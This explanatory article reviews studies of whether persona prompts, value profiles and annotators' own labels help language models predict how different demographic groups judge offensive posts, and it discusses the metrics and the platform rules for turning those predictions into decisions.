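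Atil and colleagues' own method is a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two kinds of example. Its only input is the four yes-or-no answers, which can form 16 patterns. The version they chose allows a curved boundary, so it can learn to give a pattern a verdict that no weighted vote would give. The table shows four of these patterns, with invented numbers for one group's training posts.

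| Default | Persona | Value profile | Optimised | Posts | Share the group called offensive | Majority vote | Learned verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 400 | 85% | Offensive | Offensive |
| Yes | No | No | No | 60 | 58% | Not offensive | Offensive |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | 20 | 30% | Offensive (ties count as offensive) | Not offensive |
| No | No | No | No | 250 | 25% | Not offensive | Not offensive |

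In the second row, three prompts classify the post as inoffensive, but most of the group's labels mark it as offensive, and the machine follows the labels. It can therefore learn how strict a group is as well as which prompts are reliable. The default and persona prompts include no labels from the group, so part of the combination's advantage comes from having those labels.

The learned combination beat the persona prompt by 51 pairs to 1, the value profile by 47 to 0 and the optimised prompt by 44 to 1. It also beat a voting scheme by 29 to 2, even though the scheme had an unfair advantage because the researchers tried every subset of the four prompts and kept the one that did best on the test set. Combining only two or three of the prompts did worse than combining all four.

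In six pairs, the combination had no significant advantage even over the default prompt, and five of the six involve Hispanic women. Atil and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they write that the combination outperforms single prompts in all cases.

### Who is left behind

Value profiles significantly worsened the match with Hispanic women's judgments in six of the eight models and improved it in none. The plain persona worsened the match slightly more often than it improved it. Combining the two did not significantly worsen the match in any model, but significantly improved it in only three.

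The remaining gaps may come partly from how the researchers built the profiles, using equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive examples for every group. This balance could make a strict group such as Hispanic women look more lenient than it is. Nobody has tested whether profiles that kept each group's real proportions would do better.

Wins and losses show whether a prompt helps a group. To see whether it brings the groups closer together, we can subtract the lowest F1 among the eight personas from the highest. The table gives this difference for Llama 3.1 70B, which had the highest average F1 under the default prompt.

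| Prompt | Average F1 | Lowest | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.753 | 0.68 (Asian women) | 0.82 (Native men) | 0.14 |
| Persona | 0.776 | 0.71 (Black women) | 0.84 (Native men) | 0.13 |
| Value profile | 0.775 | 0.71 (Black women) | 0.85 (Native men) | 0.14 |
| Optimised persona | 0.770 | 0.65 (Asian women) | 0.86 (Native men) | 0.21 |
| Learned combination | 0.784 | 0.70 (Black women) | 0.85 (Native men) | 0.15 |

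The average rose under every method, while the gap stayed about the same or grew. Native men have the highest score in every row, but they also have the fewest labels, so their scores are the least certain. Leaving them out makes each gap smaller but doesn't change the conclusion, since the gap is then 0.12 under both the default prompt and the learned combination.

Results for other models were mixed. With the combination, the gap shrank by 0.03 in Llama 8B and its reasoning counterpart, but grew by 0.03 in Qwen 32B and by 0.06 in the reasoning versions of Llama 70B and Qwen 14B.

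The comparison between Black and White women is more consistent. It is also the fairest in the data, because both groups called 54% of their posts offensive. On Llama 70B, the default prompt scored 0.75 for White women and 0.70 for Black women. The combination raised the score for White women to 0.78 and left the score for Black women at 0.70. The gap grew in at least seven of the eight models, from an average of 0.03 to 0.06 across those seven.

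One possible reason is that the combination had about 6,400 training labels from White women and 880 from Black women. Another is that Black women's labels in this dataset may be harder to predict. More training labels would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second. Atil and colleagues acknowledge that disparities remain under every method.

### What flagging everything would score

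All these gaps are differences in F1, which depends on how many posts a group calls offensive. Atil and colleagues don't say which version of F1 they use. The most common version is computed only on the offensive class, and Sap and colleagues use it in their own experiments on this dataset. The scores are consistent with that version, because under the default prompt, Hispanic women, who have the highest share of offensive labels, have the highest or joint-highest F1 in six of the eight models.

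Suppose that this is the version used. A filter that flags every post has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the prevalence *p*. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

The table compares this with the learned combination on Llama 70B. The last column estimates Cohen's kappa by assuming that the model flags as many posts as the group calls offensive. Precision and recall then both equal F1, and kappa is (F1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

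| Persona | Labelled offensive | F1 if every post is flagged | F1, learned combination | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 54% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| White men | 57% | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Asian women | 51% | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Asian men | 37% | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Hispanic women | 65% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Hispanic men | 50% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Black women | 54% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
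| Native men | 41% | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

For Hispanic women and Black women, the best single model with four prompts and a trained combiner gets about the same F1 as a filter that flags everything. The model still isn't useless, since its estimated kappa is well above the filter's kappa of zero.

Performance can also differ greatly between groups with the same F1. White women and Hispanic women both score 0.78, but the estimated kappa is 0.52 for White women and 0.36 for Hispanic women. Hispanic women are served much better than Black women by F1, but the two groups are served about equally badly by kappa.

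Differences in prevalence make the model's disadvantage for Black and Hispanic women, relative to Native men, look smaller than it is. A model that caught 85% of offensive posts and wrongly flagged 25% of the others for every group of annotators would have an F1 of 0.77 for Native men, 0.82 for Black women and 0.86 for Hispanic women. The real scores are instead higher for Native men than for either group of women.

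On the same assumptions, the combination misses about 30% of the posts that Black women call offensive and wrongly flags about 35% of the rest. For Native men, the figures are about 15% and 10%. Overall accuracy for Native men would be 88%, slightly above the 86% ceiling implied by agreement among all workers. Their labels must be unusually consistent or their posts unusually easy to judge, so part of the gap probably comes from the data rather than the model.

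These estimates are rough. A model that flagged fewer posts than the group did would have a somewhat higher kappa at the same F1. If Atil and colleagues averaged F1 over both classes, flagging everything would score only about 0.40 for Hispanic women and 0.35 for Black women, and the models would no longer look poor next to the flag-everything filter. Either way, the counts of wins and losses stay the same, because McNemar's test compares two prompts' right and wrong answers on the same posts.

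False positive and false negative rates for each persona would settle the question, because the first is calculated only on inoffensive posts and the second only on offensive ones. Balanced accuracy would also work as a single number. It averages the share of offensive posts a filter flags and the share of inoffensive posts it does not flag, so a filter that flags everything scores 50% whichever group supplied the labels. Kappa is nearly as good here, since the hypothetical model with fixed error rates scores 0.58 at Native men's prevalence and 0.60 at Hispanic women's.

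### Why personas lowered the number of flags

Atil and colleagues examined the poor results for Hispanic women and found that models called posts inoffensive more often under a persona prompt. Occhipinti and colleagues found that profiles mostly raised the offensiveness ratings that instruction-tuned models gave. The experiments changed different things, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

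Occhipinti and colleagues added a profile and left the question unchanged. Atil and colleagues also changed the emphasis of the question, from whether a post "could be considered offensive to anyone" to how one person would feel about it. Most posts that offend someone don't offend everyone, so the second question should produce fewer flags even if the person has no stated race or gender.

People answer these two questions differently. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked workers both questions about the same tweets. For tweets in African American English, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether the tweet could offend anyone, and 26.9% of the time when asked whether it offended them. On a scale from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", the averages were 0.55 and 0.33. The wording of a persona prompt could therefore lower the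 number of flags while the identity in it raised the number.

If the models flagged fewer posts for all personas alike, F1 should rise most for the groups that call few posts offensive and fall for the strictest group. The results largely fit this pattern. Averaged over the eight models, the persona prompt raised F1 by 0.06 for Asian men, who have the lowest share of offensive labels, and lowered it by 0.005 for Hispanic women, who have the highest. Most other groups gained 0.02 to 0.03. Native men are an exception, gaining only 0.015 despite a low share of offensive labels.

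Much of the persona prompt's success may thus come from correcting a default prompt that was too strict for most groups. It usually fits the annotators' labels better, even though they were also asked about "anyone".

Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the value-profile prompt doesn't mention feelings and did even worse for Hispanic women. A control prompt about "a person" would help separate the effect of wording from that of identity, and so would scoring each persona against every group's labels instead of only its own. If the answers given as an Asian man matched Asian men's labels no better than the answers given as a White woman did, specifying the identity would not be improving the match.

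### Reasoning models

The four reasoning models in the study are distilled, meaning DeepSeek trained them on text generated by its larger reasoning model, R1. Atil and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps small models and harms large ones. The table compares F1 under the default prompt, and its last three columns show how much F1 changed from the ordinary model to the reasoning one.

| Model | Average, ordinary | Average, reasoning | Asian men | Native men | Hispanic women |
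|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.653 | 0.653 | −0.04 | −0.08 | +0.07 |
| Llama 70B | 0.753 | 0.724 | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.695 | 0.711 | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.709 | 0.694 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The averages support the conclusion about larger models better than the one about smaller models. Both larger models got slightly worse, but only one of the two smaller ones, Qwen 14B, improved. The reasoning version of Llama 8B did better for the group that calls the most posts offensive and worse for the two that call the fewest offensive. A model that simply called more posts offensive would show the same pattern, so the change may have little to do with the quality of its social judgement.

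Persona prompts also helped the reasoning models less, with 11 wins and 5 losses, compared with 23 wins and 2 losses in the ordinary models. All five losses came from the reasoning version of Llama 8B. Atil and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may already consider several perspectives without being told to. The reasoning models' default answers should then fit the groups better than those of ordinary models, but on average they don't.

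Training for reasoning may instead push a model towards a single answer. Developers often reward the model for reaching a solution that a program can check, as in mathematics, where problems have one right answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared models trained this way with models trained on human preferences, across three tasks and five model sizes. The reasoning models were significantly worse at predicting disagreement on the posts where people's labels varied most, which are the posts where a persona would have to make a difference. The distilled models only imitate a model that had this training, so the result may not fully apply to them.

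The problem persists in a newer, stronger model. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on offensiveness. A persona prompt gave the smallest average prediction error, but people over 50 remained the hardest age group to predict. Ranges calculated from the model's labels were meant to contain the correct value for an age group 90% of the time. With the persona prompt they did so 13.3% of the time, barely more than the 11.7% without a persona, and worked examples raised this only to 53.3%. Two methods that correct the model's labels with human ones reached 95%, including for the over-50s.

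## Learning from group members' own labels

A persona prompt or value profile describes a group, and the model must infer how its members would judge a post. Researchers can instead use members' own labels to train a model or correct outsiders' estimates. Both methods work best for people who have already labelled posts, and neither determines what a platform should do when groups disagree.

### A person's record or a demographic profile

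*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, describes three ways to train a model on disputed labels. The model can learn the majority label, the spread of labels, or each annotator's own labels, and only the last method keeps track of who objected.

Orlikowski and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on DEMO's 147,297 ratings to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text. To separate what a demographic profile adds from what the person's own ratings add, they gave the model the text alone, the text with the person's age, gender, race and education, the text with an ID number for the person, or the text with both the demographic details and the ID.

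They also split the data in two ways. In one split, the test texts were new but the annotators had already appeared in training. In the other, the annotators were new. An ID number can help only with annotators seen in training, but a profile should also help with new ones if the model has learned how people with that profile tend to judge.

For annotators seen in training, the profile improved predictions on all five tasks. The ID number improved them much more, and adding the profile to the ID didn't improve them further. For new annotators, profiles and IDs improved predictions only negligibly. The scores are averages over 30 training runs, so a lucky run can't explain the contrast.

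The profile seems to have helped mainly by revealing who the annotator was. POPQUORN has 17 White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one Black man in his sixties with one, so his profile works like an ID number. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the profile helped a lot for annotators with a unique profile but gave no consistent gain for those with a very common one. People with rare profiles may also have had experiences that shape their judgement more strongly, but the large effect of the ID number makes the simpler explanation more likely.

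The evidence isn't unanimous. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which predictions were better with demographics added than with the text alone, but worse with annotator IDs added.

The test with new annotators is also weak for any single group. For offensiveness, the model was trained on ratings from 183 people and tested on 53 new ones. If 13% of each set were Black, there were about 24 Black people in training and seven in the test. Wang and colleagues also found that each attribute explains very little of the variation in ratings, so even a model that learned the group differences perfectly would have predicted ratings only slightly better. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a profile can predict one person's rating, but it is weaker evidence on whether a model can learn a group's average.

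Training on group averages has worked for opinion surveys. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) used 3,362 questions and 70,000 pairs, each matching a group with its answers. Training reduced the gap between the model's predictions and people's responses by up to 46%, and it also improved predictions for groups that were not in the training data. Toxicity datasets lack comparable averages because often only one person from a group has labeled a given post.

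Even a model trained on individuals' past labels predicts some people badly. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, including Social Bias Frames and Measuring Hate Speech. The algorithms used people's past labels and no demographics. They did worse on annotators who often disagreed with others, but not significantly worse on those who had given fewer labels.

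Some of the first effect is unavoidable, because some annotators who disagree with others are careless, and nobody can predict careless answers. The second finding concerns how many labels each person gave, so it doesn't rule out problems for small groups, where few people gave any labels.

### Which data and which designs benefit

*When Does Demographic Information Help*, the May 2026 study of hate speech detection, looked for conditions under which demographics do improve predictions. It randomly split the Measuring Hate Speech dataset into training and test data 1,400 times, always testing on comments and annotators that weren't in the training data. For each split, it trained a simple classifier with and without the annotators' demographics.

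The study measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hateful example than to a randomly chosen harmless one. A model that guesses scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. The table shows how strongly four features of the data were associated with the gain in AUC from demographics when the labels included "unclear" as a third option. An effect of 0.15 means that a one-standard-deviation rise in the feature was associated with a rise of 0.15 standard deviations in the gain.

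| Feature of the data | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among annotators in the training data | −0.29 |
| Disagreement among annotators in the test data | +0.22 |
| Number of training labels | +0.15 |
| Demographic combinations in the test data that also appear in training | +0.09 |

Annotators' demographics therefore helped most when the training labels were consistent and plentiful and the test posts were contested. In one favourable data split, adding demographics raised AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffling them among the annotators gave 64.5. In a less favourable split, they made no difference.

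These are correlations, and together the four features explain only 19% of the variation in the gain. The study sets no minimum amount of data. A small group is least likely to meet two of its conditions, plentiful labels and familiar demographic combinations.

The effect of adding demographics also depended on the model's design. The next table gives the change in AUC for each model tested.

| How the model uses demographics | Measuring Hate Speech (new annotators) | POPQUORN (familiar annotators) |
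|---|---|---|
| In a prompt, with no training | −2.24, −0.78, +1.78 | −6.90, −2.23, −8.08 |
| As text, in two small language models trained on the labels | +0.49, +0.60 | +2.43, +7.53 |
| As learned symbols before the text, in two older classifiers | −0.11, +0.15 | −0.22, +2.39 |
| As a separate correction, in the same two classifiers | +0.16, +0.32 | +2.27, +4.16 |

The last row is the study's own design. One part of the model scores the text alone, and a second part uses the demographics to adjust that score. A gate controls the size of the adjustment:

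final score = text score + α × demographic correction

The gate α is close to 0 when the text model is confident and close to 1 when it is unsure. With one classifier's settings, a post that the text model considers 95% likely to be hateful receives about 4% of the correction, while a post at 60% receives over 99%. The correction helped most on posts that divided annotators and could do harm on posts where everyone agreed.

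The gate may matter less than the separate correction. Removing the gate raised AUC slightly on Measuring Hate Speech, from 87.39 to 87.50, but lowered recall and F1.

The study attributes the larger gains on POPQUORN to the many contested comments in that dataset, but the findings of Orlikowski and colleagues suggest another reason. POPQUORN has so few annotators that the study tested on the same 262 people it had trained on, so the model could again have used a profile to identify the individual annotator. Shuffling the demographics wouldn't rule this out, because it breaks the profile's link to the individual as well as to the group. On Measuring Hate Speech, where the annotators were new, no trained model gained more than 0.60 points. This is the better estimate of what demographics add for people outside the training data, but it is an average, so results for a particular group could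 still have gotten worse.

### Correcting outsiders' guesses with a few labels

If group members are hard to recruit, researchers can ask other people what share of the group would object to a post. *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 120 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech data, half of them attacking women and half attacking men. At least 50 women and 50 men labelled each comment, which gave a fairly precise rate of objection for each gender. Another 258 people then estimated those rates.

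The estimates varied less than single labels but were systematically too low for toxic comments and too high for harmless ones. When every answer cost the same, asking group members directly always worked better. When a group member's label cost ten times as much, outsiders' estimates were more accurate if the budget was small, such as enough for only one direct label per comment. Asking outsiders to estimate both genders' views at once reduced their error.

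The best results on a small budget came from combining many estimates with one to three direct labels per comment. A simplified example shows how the correction works. Five men estimate what share of women would call each of three comments toxic, and two women label each comment. The first step mixes the two sources:

mixed estimate = α × share of the women's labels that are "toxic" + (1 − α) × men's estimate

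Here α is a weight (unrelated to the gate above), and the example sets it at 0.3.

| Comment | Men's average estimate | Women who call it toxic | Mixed estimate | Men's apparent error | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 2 of 2 | 68.5% | −13.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 60% | 1 of 2 | 57% | +3 | 67% |
| 3 | 65% | 2 of 2 | 75.5% | −10.5 | 72% |

The second step assumes that the men make the same kind of mistake on all toxic comments. Their average error is −7 points, so the method adds 7 points to each of their original estimates. Two labels provide very little evidence about one comment, but six provide more about the men's habits, so the estimate for comment 2 rises even though the women were split on it. The full method calculates each person's error separately for toxic and harmless comments, and repeats the steps several times.

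The assumption of a constant error is also the method's weak point. If men underestimated women's objections only to coded insults, the correction would be too small for those comments and too large for the rest. Duan and colleagues tested only men and women, who are easy to recruit and whose true rates they could use to choose settings such as α. They warn against replacing a group's own labels with outsiders' estimates, and the group's own labels were usually the most accurate source once the budget was large.

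### When a model estimates better than people

Amin and colleagues, whose April 2026 study uses the same 120 comments, argue that a language model can take the outsiders' place and often do better. Their argument treats every answer as an estimate of one number, the share of a group that would object. If *k* people or *k* runs of a model each give an estimate, the expected squared error of the average is

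error² = bias² + *γV* + (1 − *γ*)*V* / *k*

Bias is the average mistake, *V* is the variance of individual answers, and *γ* is the correlation between different answers' errors. Collecting more answers shrinks only the last term. If outsiders share misconceptions, asking more of them soon stops helping.

The table applies the formula to an invented comment that 70% of a group would call toxic. The last three columns give the typical error in percentage points.

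| Source | Bias | Standard deviation of one answer | *γ* | 1 answer | 5 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group members' own labels | 0 | 46 | 0 | 46 | 20 | 14 |
| Outsiders' estimates | −22 | 25 | 0.1 | 33 | 26 | 25 |
| A model's estimates | −20 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

One group member's yes-or-no label is a poor estimate of the share of the group that would answer yes, which might be 70%. The model's answer is biased but consistent, so it estimates that share better than one member's label and about as well as five. Running the model ten times adds almost no accuracy because each run has the same bias.

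By this reasoning, a model has the advantage when the budget is small, when the group is large and varied, or when the available people are outsiders. People should do better when the group is narrow and close-knit, or so rare in the training data that the model relies on stereotypes. Amin and colleagues add that some decisions are legitimate only if the affected people take part, however accurate the estimates are.

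When estimating the views of women, men and non-binary people, each of three GPT models had a lower error with a single estimate than a single person did. A single model estimate also matched the accuracy of three to five women's labels, but this is a modest standard. The average of four labels is typically off by 25 percentage points if the group is evenly split, and by 15 if 90% of it agrees. People's estimates were worse when they judged for another gender, especially when women predicted men's views, while the model's error stayed fairly stable.

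Instruction tuning seems to produce this steadiness. The tuned version of Gemma 3 12B varied by about 3 points between answers, compared with about 18 for the base version. But the tuned version had a larger average bias, about 10 points compared with about 1. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the base model's estimates may be less accurate than its low average bias suggests.

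### A group with few labels

Labels from a small group are expensive to collect, which favours using the model, but the model has probably learned less about that group. Non-binary people are the best test case in the study. Amin and colleagues recruited 97 non-binary participants and collected an average of 15 direct labels per comment from them, compared with about 54 each from women and men.

The models' error for non-binary people was only slightly higher than for the other two groups, and still lower than the error in the human estimates. The models were worse at telling groups apart. Amin and colleagues correlated the predicted difference between men's and non-binary people's ratings of each comment with the real difference. The correlation was 0.31 for male and non-binary volunteers estimating their own groups' views, but between 0.05 and 0.08 for three of the strongest models, which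 all reasoned before answering. GPT-5.1 with little or moderate reasoning came close to the volunteers.

In one case, 89% of non-binary annotators called a comment containing the words "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic. Qwen3 32B predicted 42%, reasoning that the comment did not target non-binary people. A few labels from non-binary annotators would have exposed the error.

The reference is less certain for small groups. If the true rate is 70%, an estimate from 15 labels has a standard error of about 12 points, compared with 6 points for 54 labels. On the chatbot conversations in DICES, all 16 models made larger errors as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Amin and colleagues take this as evidence that models capture the views of narrow groups less well. But DICES has only 123 raters, so the narrowest group can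 include only a few of them, and their average would be hard to predict even for a model that captured the group's views well. For several models, the error fell when the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men with a high-school education or less.

For a group with few labels, the safest way to use a model is probably in the role the men played in the worked example, with the group's own labels correcting the model's estimates. A few labels spread over many comments could reveal a constant bias in those estimates. But the reason to consult the group is to learn where it differs from everyone else, and that would take many more labels.

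### From three groups' ratings to one decision

Even if these methods worked perfectly and a platform knew how every group would judge a post, it would still have to decide whether to remove the post. The table uses an invented post that attacks Black people. In this example, 70% of Black users, 44% of Asian users and 30% of White users would call the post toxic, and the platform removes a post when the weighted share of users who would call it toxic reaches 50%.

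| Rule | Weight of Black users | Weight of Asian users | Weight of White users | Weighted share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all users | 15% | 10% | 75% | 37% | Stays |
| Target group decides | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% | Removed |
| Panel with equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 48% | Stays |
| Panel that is half Black | 50% | 25% | 25% | 54% | Removed |

A single threshold counts every user's opinion equally and holds every author to the same standard, whomever the post is about. Its main weakness is that a large group can outvote the people under attack. Even if every Black user objected to this post, the weighted share would reach only 42%. Lowering the threshold to 35% would remove the post, but it would also remove any other post that offended about a third of users, including posts that attack nobody.

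Letting the target group decide gives the choice to the people who bear the harm and are most likely to recognise a coded insult. It can also protect speech, since members who accept a reclaimed slur would vote to leave it up. But it gives every group, including religious and political movements, a veto over criticism of itself. The platform would also need another rule for posts that attack several groups or none.

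Stating a panel's weights shows people whose judgement counts, so they can dispute the choice. Majority labels have weights too, but these depend on who happened to sign up as an annotator. The risk with stated weights is that whoever sets them can also set the outcome. For example, if Asian and White members share the remaining seats equally, any panel that is at least 40% Black removes this post.

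The rules also differ in how much they depend on scarce labels. If the 70% figure came from ten Black annotators, its standard error would be about 14 points. The resulting error in the weighted share would be about 2 points under the single threshold, 7 points under the half-Black panel and 14 points when the target group decides. The half-Black panel passed the threshold by less than 4 points, so a different ten annotators could easily have reversed its decision.

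Jury learning, the panel method that Stanford researchers tested with moderators, predicts how individual annotators would vote and uses those predictions as the panel's votes. Orlikowski and colleagues note that its full model, which includes annotator IDs, does substantially better than a version that uses only demographics. A platform would therefore need past labels from real members of each group, and results from Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that the predicted votes would be least accurate for members who often dissent.
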